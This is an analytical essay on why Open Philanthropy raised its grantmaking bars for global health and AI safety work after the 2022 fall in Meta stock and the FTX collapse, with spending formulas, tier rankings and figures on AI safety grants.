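
This gives *w* = 0.65, so about 65% of available assets would have been in Meta. The share would be 58% if "almost half" means 45%, or 69% if the loss was exactly half.

But this leaves out Asana, which fell 81.5%. Because Asana fell further than Meta, every ten percentage points of the portfolio held in Asana reduces the Meta share needed to explain the loss by about 14 points.

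| Share in Asana | Share in Meta needed for a 48% loss | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 51% | 61% |
| 20% | 37% | 57% |
| 30% | 24% | 54% |

The split between the two companies affects Meta's share a lot but the total much less. In every row, more than half of the money was in the two stocks.

Choosing a row requires the value of Moskovitz's Asana shares, about $5.8 billion at the start of 2022, and an estimate of total assets. Bloomberg put his wealth at $26 billion in autumn 2021. Almost $8 billion of that was Asana stock, and nearly all the rest seems to have been Meta stock, worth about $18 billion. That matches The Daily Upside's estimate that he still owned 2% of Meta, a stake that would have been worth about $18 billion at the start of 2022. His Meta stock, his Asana shares after their fall in late 2021, and the foundation's roughly $4.3 billion add up to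 about $28 billion in January 2022.

If those estimates were right, the couple should have lost about 60% of their available assets in 2022, but they lost less than half. The simplest explanation, which Karnofsky gave, is that people had overestimated how much Meta stock the couple still owned. Assuming the same $28 billion total, with a fifth of it in Asana, a 48% loss implies that they had about $10.5 billion in Meta, or 37% of the assets. The other $12 billion or so would have been in more diversified investments.

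Meta's share of Moskovitz's assets could have been even lower. Public filings confirm only the 16.3 million Class B shares for early 2022, worth about $5.5 billion at the start of the year. If he had no other Meta shares, a 48% loss would imply total assets of about $21 billion, with 26% in Meta and 28% in Asana. Under these assumptions, 26% is probably close to the minimum for Meta, though some of the Class B shares may have belonged to trusts for other people.

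The estimate also depends on how the couple's other investments performed. If they fell 33%, like the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, the share needed in Meta drops from 65% to 48%, even with no Asana stock. If they fell only 5%, the share rises to 73%. The foundation's small loss suggests that some of those investments held up better than the index, which would point to more money in the two stocks. Grant payments also reduced assets during the year, which would point to less, but $650 million would be only 2% or 3% of a total between $21 billion and $28 billion.

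Karnofsky's caution is therefore plausible, but it does not show that Meta had been a small holding before the fall. He was writing days after the stock's low for the year, when the fall had already shrunk Meta's share of the portfolio. If the couple had started 2022 with 65% of their assets in Meta and the rest in an index fund, Meta would have made up 45% by December without their selling any shares. If they had started with 37% in Meta and 20% in Asana, Meta would have ended the year at about 25% and Asana at 7%.

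## The higher bar for global health grants in mid-2022

In November 2021, within days of Asana's record high, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give $300 million for that year to the charities GiveWell recommends, its largest gift to them yet and three times the 2020 amount. It tentatively planned to give another $500 million in each of the next two years. Berger (2021) explained in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that one reason was growth in the assets Open Philanthropy expected to distribute, which had also helped to lower the bar for GiveWell's charities by about 20%. Berger added in a footnote that the plan could change if available assets changed materially.

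On 12 May 2022, three months after Meta's stock fell 26% in one day, Karnofsky and Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its recommended grants across all causes that year and to triple them by 2025. From a base of just over $400 million, that meant about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion in 2025.

Within weeks, Open Philanthropy had cut the money for GiveWell's charities. In February, GiveWell's forecast for the year still included $500 million. By its June board update, the figure was $350 million, according to GiveWell's *Organizational Updates* (2022). Berger and Favaloro announced the change publicly on 5 July, explaining that available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021.

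Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, so its giving grew by about 60% instead of doubling. The shortfall of roughly $150 million is about the same size as the cut to GiveWell's charities, though the totals are rounded and GiveWell spends part of each allocation in later years. This rough match suggests that other programmes lost little that year. Open Philanthropy still went ahead with a $150 million contest to fund grantmaking programmes at other foundations.

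In his review of 2022, Berger expected over $700 million of grants in 2023 and dropped the goals for 2024 and 2025.

### What the bar measures

Open Philanthropy states its global health bar as a multiple of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which it calls 1x. It counts a 1% rise in income as equally good for everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500. It values an extra year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that provides one for $100 scores 1,000x. Favaloro and Berger (2021) adopted roughly that bar in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, published the day before the GiveWell announcement.

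By July 2022 the bar was 1,100x to 1,200x, so a charity had to provide a year of healthy life for about $83 to $91. GiveWell instead compares grants with the good done by giving cash directly to people in extreme poverty. Open Philanthropy estimated that a typical GiveWell grant, at 7 to 8 times cash, was worth about 900x to 1,100x on its own scale.

Funders use one bar across many programmes so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, calls this equalizing marginal philanthropic returns. If the last dollar spent on vaccines does more good than the last dollar spent on clean air, moving some money from clean air to vaccines increases the total good done.

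### How a fall in capital raises the bar

Open Philanthropy simulated many possible futures to find the best pace of spending. Waiting lets investments grow, but good opportunities become scarcer as poverty and child mortality decline. In the simulations, the best pace for GiveWell's charities and similar programmes was 8% to 10% of the relevant assets each year. At that pace, a budget of $350 million corresponds to assets of $3.5 billion to $4.4 billion, and halving the assets would halve the budget.

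A simple formula then links the budget to the bar:

v(s) = k × s^(−e)

Here *s* is yearly spending and *v* is the bar, meaning the good done by the last dollar spent. The constant *k* is larger when there are more good projects to fund. The exponent *e* measures how quickly returns fall as spending rises. Halving *s* multiplies *v* by 2^*e*, whatever the value of *k*.

In its November 2021 analysis, Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities, a rough fit to GiveWell's uncertain projections. For research and advocacy, it assumed that returns fall faster, with an exponent closer to 1. The table shows how a smaller budget changes a bar that starts at 1,000x.

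| Fall in yearly budget | New bar if *e* = 0.375 | New bar if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1,160x | 1,500x |
| 40% | 1,210x | 1,670x |
| Half | 1,300x | 2,000x |

Halving the budget therefore raises the bar by 30% in the first case and by 100% in the second. The increase depends on the value of the grants the funder has to give up. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can spend another $10 million in a district with slightly less malaria, so the grants it loses in a cut are almost as good as the ones it keeps. A research programme may run out of suitable scientists, so more money may achieve much less. In an example from Berger and Favaloro, the first $10 million for malaria research is worth 2,000x and the next $10 million only 500x.

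When both kinds of grant share a budget, a cut reduces the scalable kind more. Suppose a funder spends $50 million on nets, which are scalable, and $50 million on research, which is less so, with the last dollar doing equal good in both. If the funder loses half its budget, it must raise its bar by about 50% to keep the last dollar equally useful in both. Spending on nets then falls by two thirds, to $17 million, while spending on research falls by one third, to $33 million.

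By this reasoning, a 40% fall in assets should have cut the $500 million planned for GiveWell's charities to less than $300 million. The actual cut was 30%, because GiveWell had found many more good grants. Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of opportunities at 8 times cash or better, but now expected at least $600 million. In the formula, that increases *k* by about 13%. Like a loss of money, more good projects raise the bar, but they also justify giving GiveWell's charities a larger share of the remaining money.

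The formula gives a bar of about 1,370x with both changes included, somewhat above the 1,100x to 1,200x that Open Philanthropy chose. Open Philanthropy's own model was more detailed and allowed for limits on how fast programmes could grow. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the bar, because Favaloro and Berger were not confident they had it right to within a factor of two.

The allocation also required judgment, since Open Philanthropy's model supported anything from $250 million to $450 million. Open Philanthropy chose the middle of that range. It committed to a fixed amount early because, if it had waited to fill the remaining funding gap, each dollar from another donor could have reduced its own gift by a dollar.

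A mistake within that range would have done little harm. Open Philanthropy estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would be only as bad as wasting $5 million. The formula gives a similar figure. Raising the allocation from $350 million to $450 million lowers the value of the last dollar by 9%, so the average loss on the extra $100 million is about 4.5%, or $4.5 million.

### Why global health felt it first

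Longtermist grantmaking could absorb some budget cuts, because good projects had been scarcer than money. For example, a funder might set aside $100 million a year for AI safety but find only $60 million of projects worth funding. If its budget fell to $70 million, it could still fund them all. GiveWell's charities could use far more money in 2022 than Open Philanthropy was offering, so any cut to their grants would have reduced the work they could do.

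Staffing figures support this account. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff working on them only doubled. Berger concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly to take advantage of all the opportunities.

He also said that longtermist projects varied more in quality than global health projects. Some were far above the bar and others far below it, so a small change in the bar affected few of them, whereas many global health grants were close to it. This was a judgment about projects whose benefits are very hard to measure, and which Open Philanthropy did not score on the same scale as global health grants. The cushion also protected only current spending, because the fall in assets still reduced the unspent longtermist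 money meant for later grants.

Grants to GiveWell's charities may also have been the easiest to cut. The $500 million planned for them was tentative, whereas Open Philanthropy gave its own programme officers multi-year budgets. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wrote that such earlier commitments covered about 75% of the spending it projected for its internal global health programmes in 2024. If the proportion was similar in 2022, it could have cut little else in the portfolio quickly.

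### GiveWell raises its own threshold

GiveWell started 2022 expecting to have money left over after funding every grant that met its threshold, which was about 6 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. By July, it expected to find up to $750 million of such grants that year but to raise only $500 million to $600 million, down from the $766 million it had forecast in February. Open Philanthropy's cut accounted for more than half of the drop. Falling technology stocks and cryptocurrencies had also made other donors' gifts less certain.

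GiveWell responded by raising its threshold to about 10 times cash. A programme that did 8 times as much good as cash could have qualified in January but not in July. GiveWell also planned to pause investigations of grants that were clearly below the new level.

That was a much larger increase than the formula predicts. With an exponent of 0.375, a fall in income from $766 million to $550 million would raise a threshold of 6 times cash to only about 6.8. But a lack of money had not limited GiveWell's grants at the old threshold, so it was a poor starting point for the calculation. GiveWell makes grants throughout the year, and it was also being cautious about spending its money on weaker grants and having none left for better ones in December. GiveWell's Miranda Kaplan, answering a reader's question, agreed that its choice of threshold had been "somewhat arbitrary" and said that unpredictable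 markets were a reason to set a higher, firmer one.

By November GiveWell had found even more to fund. *Our recommendations for giving in 2022* (2022) put the total at $900 million. GiveWell aimed to raise $600 million, so $300 million of good grants would go unfunded even if it met that goal. It raised about $603 million.

However, it did not spend all of that. Grants to charities fell 18%, from $518 million to $425 million (GiveWell, 2023). GiveWell's current and former top charities received 5% more than in 2021, while other organisations and programmes received 57% less. The higher threshold seems to have hurt newer programmes most, though large grants in a single year can also affect these figures.

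GiveWell had about $164 million of the year's money left after operating costs, some of it from Open Philanthropy. It was saving partly because it expected Open Philanthropy to give less in future. GiveWell (2023) argued that funding grants at 10 times cash for two years did more good than accepting grants at 8 times cash in the first year and running short in the second. In 2021, GiveWell had aimed for $1 billion in 2025, but its new estimate was $400 million to $800 million.

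Open Philanthropy had estimated that a charity focused on saving children and 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers would save a life for $6,000 to $7,000. At that cost, the $150 million that was cut would save 21,000 to 25,000 young children. GiveWell had about $150 million unspent at the end of 2022, so much of the cut's effect probably fell on later years.

News of the original $500 million plan may have added to GiveWell's funding gap. Berger felt partly responsible for the gap because that news, along with news that GiveWell would save some of its 2021 money, had led some donors to hold back. GiveWell told its board that the message about saving money did not seem to have affected it much in 2022.

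### The bar kept rising after the market turned

Open Philanthropy raised its global health bar again in 2023, although its assets had begun to recover. The table compares the bar with the fall in available assets and the support for GiveWell's charities.

| Date | Available assets compared with the end of 2021 | Bar | Support for GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | near the peak | about 1,000x | $300 million, with $500 million a year planned |
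| July 2022 | down about 40% | 1,100x to 1,200x | $350 million |
| October 2023 | down about a third | slightly over 2,000x | $100 million a year for three years |
| March 2024 | down about 25% | about 2,000x | $100 million a year |

With the bar at slightly over 2,000x, a charity had to provide a year of healthy life for about $50, half the cost that Open Philanthropy had accepted in November 2021. GiveWell had been told to expect less funding, but its tentative figure for 2023 had still been $250 million.

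The fall in assets directly explains at most half of the rise from 1,000x. With assets down by a third, the formula gives a bar of 1,160x to 1,500x. Open Philanthropy gave two other reasons. It planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, partly because it saw more opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. It had also started programmes in areas such as air quality and aid policy, where it found good grants that competed with GiveWell's for the same money.

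The market did affect the bar indirectly, because the fall in assets was one reason Open Philanthropy reconsidered how to divide its money between the two portfolios. Once it had decided to give less to global health, a partial recovery in share prices was not enough to restore the old bar.

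## The pause in AI safety grants and the new bar, November 2022 to January 2023

In July 2022, after available assets had fallen by about 40%, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for global health grants but not for AI safety grants. It raised the AI safety bar only in November, after another large funder of AI safety work had collapsed over a few days.

That funder was the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Its Future Fund launched in February 2022, planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million of the money. The AI grants ranged from $5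 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from language models, to a few thousand dollars for students doing summer research. In early November FTX could not return its customers' deposits, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead and colleagues, who ran the fund, resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Its grantees needed a new source of money, and some feared that FTX's creditors would demand repayment of grants already received.

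### What Open Philanthropy paused

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but many FTX grantees were likely to turn to it for funding. On 10 November, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments. He hoped the pause would last about a month.

During the pause, staff could still approve a request if it was urgent and seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially if it was small. Open Philanthropy kept its calls for applications open but stopped evaluating most of the applications it received. It also honoured its existing commitments and offered money where a funding gap would seriously disrupt the work of its core grantees.

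Karnofsky gave three reasons for a higher bar. If FTX stopped giving, many more projects would compete for Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk with the market, and he named Meta's stock in particular. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were growing, and he expected both to keep growing. In the formula used for global health, the fall in capital lowers the budget, *s*, while FTX's exit and the growth of the field raise *k*, the supply of good projects.

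Open Philanthropy paused to think because its longtermist grantmakers had no numerical bar to adjust, unlike its global health staff, who could move theirs from 1,000x to 1,200x. The longtermist grantmakers had only general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

### How much of the decision came from the stock

Meta's stock had reached its low for the year a week before the pause, so the timing does not rule out the stock's fall as the trigger. But Open Philanthropy had known about most of its losses since July and had not raised the longtermist bar. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained the much higher bar by citing the decline in other funding and the growth of the field. He repeated his earlier remark about Meta only in a quotation at the top.

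According to a later account by Berger, Open Philanthropy had expected FTX eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. FTX's collapse cut the expected future funding for that work by more than half.

Suppose that Open Philanthropy had $8 billion for longtermist grants at the end of 2021 and $4 billion by November 2022. If FTX's collapse then removed more than half of the field's expected money, it removed more than the $4 billion that Open Philanthropy had left. That loss would be at least as large as the $4 billion Open Philanthropy had lost in the market.

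Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that halving the money in a field doubles the value of the last dollar. In the lowest case, it expected $4 billion from FTX. The FTX collapse and the market decline together would then have reduced the field's money from $12 billion to $4 billion and tripled the bar, while either alone would have left $8 billion and raised the bar by half. If Open Philanthropy had expected $8 billion from FTX, the collapse alone would have doubled the bar, and the market decline alone would have raised it by a third.

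Meta played a smaller part than the market. Berger wrote that Meta's price drove "much — but by no means all" of the change in assets. If 37% of the assets were in Meta at the start of 2022, as estimated earlier, Meta caused about half of that year's loss. It would then account for at most about a quarter of the rise in the bar, before allowing for the field's growth. If the share was 65%, the upper limit would be closer to 45%.

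This calculation relies on an expectation about FTX that Berger himself calls very wrong in hindsight. But Open Philanthropy had made its earlier grants under that expectation, so it had a real reason to change the bar when the expectation proved wrong.

The grants FTX had already awarded also suggest a large shock. Sempere (2022) guessed in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* that 50% to 80% of the $160 million had gone to longtermist work, or $80 million to $128 million in about six months. In a comment on Karnofsky's January post, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million in Open Philanthropy's public database since July 2021. That is about $78 million every six months, so by Sempere's guess FTX had been giving at least as fast.

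Sempere also plotted Open Philanthropy's yearly grants against Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and saw little correlation. Alex Altair saw a fairly strong correlation in the same chart, with only 2018 clearly out of line. Neither reading helps much here, because yearly totals can't distinguish a reaction to share prices from the ordinary growth of a young grantmaker.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

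The pause lasted about seven weeks and ended around the turn of the year. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen the new bar.

Staff began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. Each team's leader ranked that team's grants. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. They relied on rough estimates of impact and their own intuition, and could split a grant if, for example, the first $1 million seemed much more useful than the next.

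With the ranked list, Open Philanthropy could try different budgets and see which real grants it would have had to refuse.

The instructions favoured large grants, because they told staff to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. For example, if a $10 million grant does 9 units of good per dollar and a $100,000 grant does 10, someone who could make only one should choose the large grant, which does 90 times as much good in total. But someone dividing a budget among many grants should fund the small one first, because each dollar does more. After discussing this with Bastian Stern, Karnofsky concluded that impact per dollar was the better test. He suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

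Staff then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They agreed to fund tiers 1 through 4, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions. The table applies Karnofsky's percentages to Belfield's total of $235 million, which may differ from the amount Open Philanthropy ranked.

| Tier of the past grant | Share of dollars | Approximate amount | Under the new bar |
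|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or better | 40% | $94 million | Fund |
| 5 | 30% | $71 million | Fund if the grant takes little time to investigate and does not imply a very long commitment |
| Below 5 | 30% | $71 million | Do not fund |

Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% of the past spending would still qualify, which amounts to assuming that half of tier 5 would pass. Based on Belfield's total, about $106 million of grants would not have met the new bar.

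These percentages are shares of grant dollars, so they do not show how many grantees were below the bar. The ten largest grants made up more than half of Belfield's total. One of them, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made up 17%. Moving that grant up or down a tier could have changed the percentages more than moving dozens of small ones.

Karnofsky stressed that the other 45% were not bad grants. They had cleared a lower bar, set when money seemed more plentiful. Berger gives Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy, as an example. FTX was making huge commitments at the time, which lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar, and the purchase would not have cleared the new one. Berger later regretted the grant because it damaged other people's reputations. But he did not see falling below the later bar as a big problem in itself,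 because if all of a funder's grants still looked good after its expected funding halved, it would have been too cautious before.

Karnofsky expected longtermist grants to stay flat or grow over the following years despite the higher bar, which could happen if the number of good projects grew quickly enough. If only 55% of projects that would have met the old bar meet the new one, the pool must grow by 82% to keep total spending the same. Berger later estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year, the pool would take about a year and a half to grow that much, and FTX's former grantees enlarged it immediately.

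### How much a fund can spend each year

To choose the cut, Open Philanthropy estimated how much yearly spending would use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

Suppose a fund starts with capital *K*, earns a return of *r* a year after inflation, and pays out the same amount *S* at the end of each year for *T* years. To make a payment *t* years from now, it needs to set aside only S / (1 + r)^t today, because investment returns will supply the rest. Adding up all the payments gives:

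K = S × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

Rearranged, this gives yearly spending as a share of the initial capital:

S / K = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

Under the formula, a two-year fund with $100 and a 5% return can spend $53.78 a year. The fund grows to $105 in the first year, and the first payment leaves $51.22. That grows to $53.78 in the second year, exactly enough for the second payment.

The next table shows what happens if capital falls from $8 billion to $4 billion. It uses the same 5% return, which is also the figure in Karnofsky's post.

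| Years until the money runs out | Yearly spending as a share of initial capital | From $8 billion | From $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $1,848 million | $924 million |
| 10 | 13.0% | $1,036 million | $518 million |
| 20 | 8.0% | $642 million | $321 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $438 million | $219 million |
| Never | 5.0% | $400 million | $200 million |

Spreading the spending over 50 years instead of 20 reduces the yearly amount by only about a third, because returns pay for most of the later grants. The assumed return matters about as much. Over 20 years, a fund could spend 6.7% a year if it earned 3%, or 9.4% if it earned 7%.

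The $4 billion is an illustration, but it is close to what public estimates imply. In a comment on Karnofsky's November statement, a reader quoted a forecast by Nathan Young and others that put Moskovitz and Tuna's own money at $6 billion to $10 billion and Open Philanthropy's at $3 billion to $6 billion. The midpoints add up to $12.5 billion. Moskovitz gave some support to the lower part of the Open Philanthropy range when he told Sempere that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was close but left out about $3 billion in foundations. For planning, Open Philanthropy assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all its funding, which would be $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion of the $12.5 billion.

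Karnofsky also wrote that under the new bar, spending could roughly double before reaching the pace that would exhaust the capital in about 20 years. Planned annual spending was therefore about 4% of the capital, or $160 million on $4 billion, almost the same as the $157 million a year in Belfield's count.

Open Philanthropy could lose half its capital without cutting its longtermist budget because it was spending well below the 20-year ceiling. Its $160 million budget would have been a quarter of the $642 million ceiling at the end of 2021, and was still only half of the ceiling after the capital halved. A fund already spending the full $642 million would have had to cut its grants by $321 million a year.

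The fall in assets instead reduced Open Philanthropy's room to grow. If its spending had risen by 50% a year, in line with Berger's estimate for good projects, it would have reached the old ceiling in about 3.4 years and the new one in 1.7, about 20 months sooner.

It also left much less room for FTX's grantees. At Sempere's estimate of the FTX fund's early pace, replacing all its longtermist grants would have cost $160 million to $256 million a year and raised Open Philanthropy's spending to between $320 million and $416 million. The old ceiling would have covered that easily, but the new one would have covered only the low end of that range. Six months of grants from a new fund is a poor basis for a yearly rate, and Open Philanthropy would not have wanted to replace every grant. Still, it could have replaced far more of them with its 2021 assets.

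Some readers thought that even 20 years was too long. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy did not plan to spend its AI money in 5 to 10 years, since many forecasters had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to spread alignment research grants over 50 years if human-level AI would arrive in 20. At 4% a year, the fund would have spent less than its expected returns, so its capital would have kept growing.

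Karnofsky answered in March 2023 that a funder might want to keep money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it could see more clearly what would help. Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer gave some reason to save. He agreed that faster spending could make sense if the grants below the bar were good enough, but after looking through the ranking he did not think they were. So the disagreement was partly about the ranking, which readers could not see. To spend $4 billion in ten years, Open Philanthropy would have had to find $518 million of grants a year, more than three times its recent total.

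### A bar set by budget and a bar set by value

In theory, Karnofsky preferred a value-based bar, under which the funder would compare each grant with everything it might support later, perhaps by how much each dollar reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe. Berger and Favaloro had described a similar ideal ranking for global health. Open Philanthropy instead used a budget-based bar. It chose a reasonable rate of spending and funded the best grants that fitted within it.

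The two methods give different answers when good projects arrive unevenly. Suppose a funder has $200 million to spend over two years, with no investment returns. Grants that do 10 units of good per dollar can absorb $150 million in the first year but only $50 million in the second. Grants that do 4 units per dollar are plentiful in both years. A funder with a fixed budget of $100 million a year does 1,000 million units of good in the first year and 700 million in the second, for a total of 1,700 million. A funder with a value-based bar of 10 spends $150 million and then $50 million, for a total of 2,000 million units, or about 18% more.

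But to set its bar at 10, the funder must know in the first year what the second will offer, and be able to tell a 10 from a 4. Karnofsky had made and seen several attempts at such estimates for longtermist grants. None had produced advice he believed or understood well enough to follow over his informal judgment. He thought a much larger effort might succeed, but that staff could better spend the time finding and evaluating grants.

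The same difficulty made it hard to tell how much the bar had risen, since a ranking shows that one grant is better than another but not by how much. Benjamin Todd asked whether the weakest grant above the new bar was two or three times as good as the weakest above the old one, and Karnofsky had no good answer.

Open Philanthropy had considered both approaches years earlier. In 2016 it was budgeting 5% of its available capital a year, although its actual grants were well below that. It was also trying to compare current grants with the last dollar it would ever give. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) called his guess about that last dollar "very tentative" and unstable.

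A budget-based bar also depends on how the funder divides its money between causes. In a comment on Karnofsky's November statement, Will Aldred suggested that Open Philanthropy move some global health money to longtermist work, because FTX's exit had changed the balance between them. Jonathan Paulson replied by asking whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived. After 50 votes, readers were almost evenly split on Aldred's idea. Open Philanthropy left the question for its longer review and used the range of 30% to 50% in the meantime.

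### When a higher bar is wasteful

David Denkenberger objected that funders short of money need not raise the bar if more is likely to arrive. If effective altruism kept attracting billionaires, he argued, its funders could keep spending at the 2022 rate, or faster, despite the loss of FTX.

The reasoning is that a funder's bar should not change predictably. Suppose a funder refuses grants worth less than 10 units per dollar this year but expects to accept grants worth 6 next year. It would turn down a grant worth 8 now and later spend the same dollar on one worth 6. It should instead lower this year's bar and raise next year's until moving money between the years no longer helps. A commenter named Jakob compared a bar set this way to a martingale, which in mathematics is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

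Investment returns change the rule slightly. A dollar saved at 5% becomes $1.05 in a year, so today's bar should be 1.05 times the bar the funder expects next year. A bar of 10 today is consistent with an expected bar of about 9.5 next year, but not with one of 6.

Jakob added that a large, unexpected loss should still raise the bar. Before November, Open Philanthropy had expected FTX to provide billions in future funding. Once that prospect was gone, Open Philanthropy's best estimate of every future bar rose, so it had to raise the current bar too.

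Denkenberger's point therefore depends on how predictable the recovery was. A fall in Meta's stock did not by itself give Open Philanthropy good reason to expect a rebound, because investors who foresaw one would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. The prospect of new donors was a better reason to expect funding to recover, and Karnofsky assumed that some would eventually appear. But he expected good projects to grow faster than capital over the next few years. That forecast implies a rising bar, so the same rule would have favoured raising it early.

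### Whether FTX had already done the vetting

Jakob also argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend more. It had often blamed slow longtermist growth on a lack of good projects that were ready to start. Now there were many such projects, already vetted by people it trusted, and some were under way. Supporting them until they found other funders would take little staff time and would reassure future founders that their work would not end if a single funder failed.

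James Ozden replied that FTX had chosen these projects when money was plentiful and the bar was lower. Some might never find another funder, so bridge funding could become a permanent commitment. He preferred grants of about three months to help people in the weaker projects move on. Michael Dickens thought both were right, because Open Philanthropy had more good projects to choose from and less reason to fund all of them. Jakob then suggested asking the former FTX staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those.

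FTX's own figures weaken the case for relying on its vetting, especially for AI. By June, 60 of its 76 AI grants, worth $11 million of the $20 million total, had come through "regrantors", outsiders to whom the fund had given budgets. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they screened these grants mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by value even without deferring much to the regrantors, though they were judging by FTX's bar.

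In its call for applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy said it would judge them by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, while taking into account the value of stability. It warned that it might refuse a sizeable fraction of the applications. People could also apply if they had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for the exchange's creditors.

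One reader asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee that it would cover any FTX money grantees had to return, since this might cost little and spare them a lot of worry. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such a programme. Another reader pointed out that a guarantee could encourage creditors to sue, because a small charity with no money is more worth suing if it has a rich backer.

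### The unpublished tier list

Karnofsky published percentages but not the tiers of individual grants. A commenter, weeatquince, who had worked on new charities with the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, asked for the full list. Founders of global health charities could look up what GiveWell funded and why, whereas biosecurity founders could see which grants Open Philanthropy had made but not how good a new project had to be. This made people hesitant to start one. Other funders could also have used the list to find gaps.

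Another reader, Aleks_K, worried that people would treat a grant's tier as a grade for the whole organisation. Two projects at one charity might belong in different tiers, and outsiders would not know the private information behind either ranking. A reader named Jason added that staff had probably taken the most care with grants near the expected cutoff, so it would be safer to assume that any ranking could be off by one tier.

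Several leaders, including Peter Wildeford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, offered to have their own results published even if they were poor. Belfield replied that Open Philanthropy might still have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to dispute their tier first. One commenter, Linch, joked that he would volunteer any organisation he founded, but only if its tier was "pretty good". A voluntary list would also be misleading if mainly organisations with good results agreed to appear on it.

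Zach Stein-Perlman suggested telling each grantee its tier privately, which would help it judge its chances of renewal without ranking it in public. As far as Wildeford knew, Open Philanthropy had not done that either.

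## AI safety funding under the higher bar, 2023 and 2024

In January 2023, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants to stay flat or grow despite the higher bar. He was roughly right about the portfolio as a whole, but grants for technical AI safety (research on AI systems themselves rather than on policy) were lower in 2024 than in 2022. Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes grew at first, from over $650 million in 2022 to over $750 million in 2023.

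### The grants year by year

Published counts of these grants use different definitions, so the table lists them separately. Amounts are in millions of dollars. Evaluations test what an AI system can do, for example whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

| Year | Technical research without evaluations | All technical research | Wider or different counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | at least 50 (two multi-year grants) |
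| 2022 | 62 | – | 72 (all grants labelled as AI risk) |
| 2023 | 43 | – | 46 (research on risks from advanced AI) |
| 2024 | about 25 | about 50 | 168 (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) |

The first column's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024), which categorized grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, mostly by title. For 2024, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported roughly $50 million for technical research. About $25 million of that went to benchmarks for AI agents, leaving about $25 million for other technical research.

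The $72 million for 2022 is the sum of 47 grants listed in the database under AI risk for that year. About $11 million of it went to policy work, and the rest is close to the $62 million in the first column. The $46 million for 2023 comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide for people seeking grants.

The 2021 figure is a minimum, made up of $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and about $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Counting by award date puts all of that money in 2021. Large grants also distort 2022, when three of them made up more than half of the year's $72 million. Approving one large grant in December instead of January could therefore change the trend.

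### Did funding stay flat or grow?

Technical grants for work other than evaluations fell by 30% in 2023, and by 2024 they were about 60% below their 2022 level. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* had projected a fall of more than 80%. It found $28 million of technical grants by October 2024, of which 68% was for evaluations, and scaled the rest up to a full-year estimate of $10.8 million, less than half of what Berger's figures imply. Open Philanthropy often publishes grants months after making them, so a count made during the year is usually too low.

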